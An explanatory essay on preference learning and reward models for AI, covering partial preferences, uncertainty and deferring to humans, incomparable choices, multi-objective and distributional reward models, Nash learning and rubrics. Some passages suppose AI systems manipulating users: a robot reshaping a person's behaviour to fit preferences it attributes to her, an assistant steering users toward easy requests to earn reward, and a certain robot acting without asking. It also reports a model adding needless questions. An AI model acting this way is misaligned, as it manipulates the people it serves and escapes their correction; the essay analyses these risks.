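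Rohin Shah discusses this problem in *What is ambitious value learning?*, which is about learning a utility function good enough for an AI system to do better for people than they could do for themselves. A commenter proposed starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah replied that this allows for mistakes in everything people do except those statements, which may also be wrong. For example, people may say they don't want an AI system to influence their values, although they would be better off hearing its arguments. The commenter agreed that they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

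### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong is open about the normative assumptions in his own proposal. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function*, a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he explains that an AI system would do most of the inference, but people would decide what counts as a preference and how to combine them.

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models of the world. For example, someone might imagine going to a film and think it would be better with a friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it concerns one small situation and ignores the rest of the world. This approach avoids the theorem, since two people can behave identically but imagine different things. It also requires a normative choice to give these mental judgements more weight than behaviour.

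The system would then combine the partial preferences into one utility function. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong suggests adding up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He would be more cautious in combining preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, to avoid sacrificing any one of them too much. The choice of method can change the result. With the three letters of condolence, adding scores ruled out the compromise, while judging each letter by its worse score favoured it. People's own views about how to combine their preferences could override these defaults.

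Armstrong wants an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and says that something has gone wrong if a small change to the process leads to disaster. He is wary of simply revising someone's values until they are consistent, because the person could end up with very different values. But keeping the values close to the original ones is also a normative choice, and leaves less room for moral growth. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and thought afterwards that there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

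This method would give each person a single utility function, but it does not show that they already had one. Armstrong describes the function as something to construct, and wants one mainly because a utility function is more likely than a less orderly set of goals to stay stable in an AI system that can modify itself.

### Keeping the learner uncertain

Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, proposes that an AI system should never be sure it has found the right utility function. Benavoli and colleagues summarise his three principles: the system's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

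Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a simple game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether it should go ahead. Suppose the robot could book Nora a holiday, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking it at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Nora always knows what she wants, asking her is worth 6 on average, because she will turn down a bad holiday.

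If Nora gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so it is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure that she would like the holiday, asking would be better only if she were wrong less than 5% of the time. If it were certain, it could never gain by asking, and would lose if she ever made mistakes.

This gives an uncertain robot a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions. If the robot thought Nora was equally likely to say what she wanted or the opposite, it would learn nothing from her answer. Asking would be worth 1, so the robot would book the holiday without asking.

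More worryingly, Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that if Nora is not fully rational and the robot can change how she behaves, it could better satisfy the preferences it attributes to her by making her maximise them perfectly. They acknowledge that their model does not yet include concepts such as self-determination, which might give the robot a reason not to do this.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

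Benavoli and colleagues prove that a learner can mistake incomplete preferences for irrationality. Suppose a rater gives reply A a score of 3 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and gives reply B scores of 1 and 2.8. The rater cannot rank the replies, but has to choose one. Benavoli and colleagues assume that in such cases people weigh the two scores, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing A is then approximately:

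P(A chosen over B) ≈ Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|))

Here d₁ = 2 and d₂ = −1.8 are A's leads in honesty and kindness. The average weight on honesty is t, and its standard deviation is τ. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the rater chooses A about 60% of the time.

A learner that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 40% as errors. But the rater is rational in the sense that they would never choose a reply that is worse in both respects. If the learner is also certain of its estimate of the rater's utility function, it expects a worse outcome if the rater decides, so it acts without asking, as the robot that is certain about Nora's holiday does.

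Slightly improving one reply, as in the small improvement argument, could reveal the misunderstanding. The rater would always choose a corrected version of A over the original, but would still waver between the corrected version and B.

The result depends on how people make forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of choosing at random have the same effect. But a rater who always settled such conflicts in favour of honesty would look perfectly consistent, and the learner would miss the gap. They recommend letting people say they cannot compare two options, so the learner does not have to guess why their choices vary.

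## Reward models with more than one number

Developers can give each answer a list or range of scores, fit a reward model to each person, predict comparisons without scores, or grade answers against written criteria. These methods avoid reducing every judgement to one score per answer. Each fixes a different failure of the standard reward model, but the system still has to give the user one answer.

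### A separate score for each objective

The simplest change is to ask raters about one quality at a time. A rater compares two replies for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, and the developer trains one reward model on each set of judgments. As with other vector rewards, the developer can combine the scores in a weighted sum and change the weights later, but some compromises between the qualities can't be reached with any choice of weights.

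*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a 2025 method by Ni Mu and colleagues in which raters see a set of weights and judge which option is better under those weights. A program can use the answers to learn good behaviour for many weightings. Drago and colleagues object that this places an extra burden on raters, who have to put numbers on their values. Few people could say which of two condolence letters is better if honesty counts for 0.7 and kindness for 0.3.

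Qualities can also be hard to judge separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A bereaved person may want comfort, so a rater who scores helpfulness may already be taking kindness into account. A separate kindness score would then count it twice.

### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

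In their own method, Drago and colleagues ask raters one question about each pair of options but accept four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers commonly discard a pair when the rater cannot decide, but Drago and colleagues keep it because the rater may have found a conflict between objectives.

Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each reply d scores, one per objective. Let δ₁ to δ_d be the first reply's leads over the second, and let m be the average lead. Each possible answer then has a strength:

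- **First better:** (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- **Second better:** −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- **Equal:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ·√((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²) + β

The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread across objectives. The numbers α and β describe how readily the rater answers "equal" and "incomparable", and γ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

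Suppose the objectives are honesty and kindness, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first reply leads by 4 in honesty and trails by 4 in kindness, the average lead is 0 and the square root is √32, or about 5.66. "Incomparable" has a strength of 2.83, "equal" has 1, and the other two have 0. The exponentials are 16.9, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the rater answers "incomparable" 78% of the time. Other pairs give:

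| Lead in honesty | Lead in kindness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 65.7% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | −4 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 78.2% |
| 6 | −2 | 27.2% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 62.3% |

These figures reproduce the small improvement argument. When the honest reply's scores rise by 2, raters usually judge it better than its original version (the row with leads of 2 and 2). Yet they still usually call the improved reply and the kind one incomparable (the last row).

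### Why this model is harder to train

Training minimises the same logarithmic penalty as for an ordinary reward model. In the standard formula, this penalty is a convex function of the score gap, so a program that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest point.

Drago and colleagues prove that no formula for the four answers can keep this property and also behave sensibly. By "sensibly" they mean that "equal" is the likeliest answer when all leads are zero, "better" when one reply is far ahead on everything, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on something. For the proof, imagine pairs whose leads are x in honesty and −x in kindness, with x running from very negative to very positive:

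1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability stays above 1/4 and its penalty levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line.
2. In the middle, "equal" must be likelier than p, so p is below 1/2. If "equal" kept any probability at one end, convexity would make it at least as likely there as in the middle, and it would beat "incomparable" where it should lose. So its probability falls to zero at both ends.
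3. "First better" and "second better" share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Both must stay below p, so each keeps more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their penalties level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
4. If three of the probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equal" is zero at the ends, so it is zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

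In the worked example, the penalty for "incomparable" is 1.74 when the replies are equal and 0.25 when x is 4 or −4, so the penalty has two valleys with a hill between them. Training can settle in the wrong valley. Drago and colleagues' upper limit on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the lowest point for two objectives but leave the problem open for three.

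They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. Suppose we know which reply a rater prefers in every pair, and in which pairs they prefer neither. The fewest scores that can represent these preferences is the fewest complete rankings for which the rater prefers one reply to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. Finding this number is NP-hard, and even checking whether three rankings are enough is NP-complete, so no known method works quickly on every large set of replies. This is a worst-case result, and a developer could still train models with one, two and three scores and see which best predicts judgements held back from training.

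A more serious problem is that we cannot tell from the answers what the scores mean. With two objectives, we cannot tell which score belongs to which objective, or how large the conflicts are relative to the total. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well. For example, we can replace each of a reply's three scores with twice the reply's average minus that score. Leads of 3, 0 and 0 over another reply then become −1, 2 and 2. The total and spread are unchanged, so the formula predicts the same answers, even though the reply now trails on the objective where it used to lead.

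The total of the scores is all that a developer can always recover from the comparisons, so a developer who wants a score for honesty still has to ask about honesty. With four or more objectives, no value of γ guarantees both that large conflicts count as incomparable and that a reply at least as good on every objective is more likely to be called better than incomparable.

Drago and colleagues illustrate their results in a simulated grid world, so they do not show how human raters would use the fourth answer. Some people might choose it because they are tired or the question is unclear, as probably happened when Nielsen and Rigotti made their gambles harder to read.

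### A range of scores for each answer

A reward model can also give each answer an average score and a spread, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method. The spread helps detect answers that divide people. Suppose raters' scores follow bell curves with averages of −3 for a weak answer, 0 for a middling one and 3 for a strong one, each with a standard deviation of 1. The middling answer beats the weak one 98% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time. If people loved or hated the middling answer, so that its standard deviation was 5, these figures would be 72% and 28%.

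A developer who sees a wide spread can collect more judgements or choose an answer that fewer people hate. But the spread does not show who disagrees or why, and a single rater who keeps changing their mind can produce the same spread as a group of raters who disagree with each other.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) keeps one score per answer but lets the strength of preference vary. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same reliability parameter, β, for every comparison, while MixDPO learns a distribution of β values. Suppose β is 0.2 in half of the comparisons and 5 in the other half. People would choose the higher-scoring answer 77% of the time at a score gap of 1, and 82% at a gap of 3. A single β that fits the first figure would predict 97% for the second. MixDPO can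 therefore allow for many dissenting choices even when the gap is large.

Imai and colleagues tested the method on two small language models and three datasets, including PRISM. On one model, Pythia-2.8B, they report an 11.2-point improvement in overall performance, measured by having GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained model's answers with those of a version that had not learned from preferences. On PRISM, Pythia's fit to human choices improved when each demographic group counted equally, but stayed about the same when averaged over all comparisons. The gains were largest where preferences seemed to vary most.

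Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because the researchers tried several settings for MixDPO but used a common default for DPO. MixDPO also assumes that β is positive, so it allows people to differ in how strongly they prefer an answer but not in which answer they prefer. For example, it cannot represent a disagreement between a rater who puts honesty first and one who puts kindness first.

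### Rewards fitted to a person or group

People who rank answers in opposite orders need different reward functions. To learn these, developers must record who made each judgement. They can then train a separate model for each group, train one model that takes a description of the user as input, or search for clusters of people who make similar choices.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster can predict choices well without matching any real community or stable value. They recommend checking whether the same clusters appear in different samples and predict answers to new questions. Labels such as age or country can instead lead a model to stereotype. Researchers can detect this by including questions on which the groups agree and checking whether the model still gives different answers for each group.

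Learning one simple preference takes little data. If someone picks the shorter of two replies 80% of the time, a majority of ten comparisons will favor the longer reply less than 1% of the time. But tone, politics, risk and honesty each need their own comparisons, and most users will not supply them.

Personal rewards avoid averaging over people when an answer affects only its reader. A shared safety rule still needs some way of combining people's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every group gets equal weight, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. With one secular group and one Christian group, Christians have half the weight. If the developer splits the Christians into Catholics and Protestants, they have two thirds, although nobody's opinion has changed. A personal reward is also still a single number, with the same limits.

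### Predicting comparisons without scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) allows for cycles by replacing the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two answers together as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. These probabilities need not be consistent with any scoring of the answers on a single scale.

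The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

best policy = the π that maximises the lowest value of P(π preferred to π′) over all rivals π′

In one version, the current language model writes one answer and a blend of the current and original models writes another. The preference model estimates the probability that the current model's answer is preferred, and that estimate is the reward.

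Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three types of people. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. The group's preferences then form a cycle. A reward model scores answer 1 highest, so the trained system always uses it. Nash learning mixes the answers, using the first 35% of the time, the second 35% and the third 30%. If the three types instead made up 36%, 32% and 32% of people, the reward model's top answer would switch to 2, while the Nash mixture would change only to 32%, 32% and 36%.

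Munos and colleagues think the mixture suits a diverse population better. However, chance decides which answer a user gets, so people who like an answer are no more likely to get it than people who don't. The method also counts how often an answer wins but ignores how much is at stake, so it can choose an answer with a lower average value. And a predicted probability of 50% could mean that people are indifferent, evenly split, or unable to compare the two answers.

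Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text and used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the results. Such a test is weak evidence about how well the method serves people with different values.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with points for each. A person or a language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. A rubric for a condolence letter might give 4 points for getting the facts right, 3 for acknowledging the loss and 2 for being brief. In a related method called constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Developers then train the model on the revisions.

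Rubrics help when raters understand "helpful" differently or settle on a trade-off because of something in the first example. They also put the trade-off in writing, so other people can dispute it. But somebody still has to choose how many points each criterion is worth, the grader has to apply each criterion correctly, and the total is a weighted sum with the usual faults.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested something close to that last requirement. They gave language models a precise standard for a good allocation of houses or partners, listed several candidate solutions, and asked for one that met the standard. The models often chose wrongly even when a valid solution was listed, and nearly all the wrong choices met a weaker version of the standard. A grader that made the same mistake would reward answers that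 fell slightly short. Checking whether a letter acknowledges a loss should be much easier, though, because these problems involved dozens of interlocking preferences.

### When language models replace raters

Developers also use language models in place of human raters to compare answers. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) could recognise when the available information does not settle a comparison.

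Suppose someone ranks four objects from first to fourth. We can't tell from this ranking whether they would prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third together. In almost every comparison of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked object, and they seldom labeled this choice as based on an assumption. They chose that bundle even when it held only one object and the other held 20. In effect, they gave the top object lexical priority, though nobody had stated that it had any.

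If language models compared conflicting values in the same way, they would give a confident verdict even where people have no settled preference. A developer could then take the data as evidence that people's preferences were complete. Drago and colleagues' method would have no conflicts to learn from, because no comparison would be marked "incomparable".

The models did not always err in this direction. In another task, they saw a partial ranking and had to work out whether a chain of stated preferences connected two items. Claude and Gemini often gave a verdict when there was no chain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when there was one. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option made Gemini better at recognising unconnected pairs, but led Claude to choose it for connected pairs too.

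Letting the models write code did not solve the problem with bundles. They stopped making the errors caused by long lists, but they got every unsettled bundle comparison wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program.

These tests concern missing information, which is different from a person's inability to compare two values. But a model that can't detect when a ranking leaves a question open is unlikely to reliably identify whether a person's values leave one open.

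### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what reward models are for as well as their form. They suggest that researchers model human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately by each value that matters.
2. **Commensurate.** The person works out how the values trade off in this situation, as far as they can. Some options may remain unranked.
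3. **Decide.** The person acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps.

Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure one without political freedom. The person can easily say which country is freer and which is safer, but may be unable to say how much safety would make up for the lost freedom. A single utility function would record only the final choice, not the difficulty of making it.

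Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. They think such rewards are unsuitable for an assistant that works with somebody for years. Making the reward depend on the user's current instruction creates a new danger. If easy instructions earn 10 points on average and hard ones earn 6, a system that maximises its total reward over time has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for easy things.

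They propose aligning AI systems with norms for their roles instead of preferences. They argue that RLHF already does this to some extent, because raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, and are not asked what they want for themselves. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, which does not assume it knows what a person wants, helps with hard choices without claiming to know which option is best, leaves room for the person's values to change, and may refuse to harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these norms.

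A defender of preferences can reply that people support such norms because they prefer assistants that follow them, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have only replaced preferences about individual answers with preferences about how assistants should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that people can examine and criticise the reasons behind a norm, whereas a preference is only somebody's ranking of one thing above another. That difference matters when people debate a norm, but it may disappear in training if developers collect judgements about good assistance and fit a single score to them.

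Norms can also conflict. When Alice asks her assistant to ignore her earlier instruction and order fast food, it would respect her values by refusing but her autonomy by complying. The ideal of a good assistant does not determine how to balance the two. People will disagree about this, so people negotiating norms will face some of the same difficulties as those combining preferences.

The three-stage model is also difficult to learn from behaviour. A program that infers values, trade-offs and a way of deciding has even more ways to explain the same choice than one that infers a reward and a planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not be enough. They suggest using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "honest", but the errors Hosseini and colleagues found show that this knowledge needs checking.

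### Choosing without a fixed scale

The defenders' reply to vector rewards applies to all these alternatives, because a system must eventually act, and its answer trades some of one value for another. Defenders can add that stating the trade-off in a reward function is better than leaving it to whatever happens at the last step.

Each choice involves a trade-off, but the trade-off can differ from one choice to the next. Suppose a writer sends an honest letter on Monday rather than a slightly improved version of a kind one. On Tuesday, in the same circumstances, the writer sends the original kind letter rather than a slightly improved version of the honest one. The writer never sends a letter that is both less honest and less kind than the alternative. Yet no single scale fits both choices and ranks each improved letter above its original. So having to act does not show that the writer has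 a utility function.

Waiting to settle the trade-off is useful because some decisions can be made without settling it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should act without asking if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If each possible preference allows some action but no action suits them all, the system should ask the user. If no action meets the user's requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

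Suppose three replies score (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2.5, 2.5) for honesty and kindness. If the weight on honesty is anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the balanced reply is at least as good as the others, so an assistant can send it without knowing the exact weight. If only the other two replies are available, which is better depends on whether the weight on honesty is above 0.5, so the assistant has a reason to ask which quality matters more.

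A system with a single utility function can also ask questions, like the robot that was unsure whether Nora would enjoy a holiday. The two approaches may lead to the same behaviour when the user has settled trade-offs, but they differ when the user has none. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a system that assumes a hidden utility function may then mistake the user's wavering for error and stop asking. A system that allows for gaps in the user's preferences can set out what each option gives up and leave the decision to the user.

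Asking takes up the user's time, and the wording of the question may create the preference that the system then records. Some people would also rather have the assistant choose. A more modest advantage of settling trade-offs openly is that users and regulators can see which weights a developer chose and object to them.

### Whether single scores are good enough

Current systems handle many of these decisions well. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 4,320 tasks involving apartments, meetings, allocations and matching, and it correctly chose whether to act, ask or relax a requirement in 92.57% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, so needless questions and proposed changes were a bigger problem than overconfidence. But the missing preferences in these tasks had definite answers, so the results do not show how the model would treat a person who has no answer.

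Direct comparisons of training methods suggest that the benefit of a richer model depends on how much people's preferences differ. In Shirali and colleagues' test, simulated users differed only in preferred reply length, and pooled training did nearly as well as a method that corrects for such differences. Imai and colleagues found that when preferences were uniform, MixDPO's learned distribution of β shrank towards a single value, which makes the method almost the same as DPO. These results support keeping the simpler model for tasks on which people largely agree.

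Some failures that look like faults of the reward may also be fixable by changing the prompt, without further training. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used 540 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, one task called for action and the other for a question or a changed requirement. GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 76.67% of pairs, and in 98.33% when the prompt spelled out what a response had to contain.
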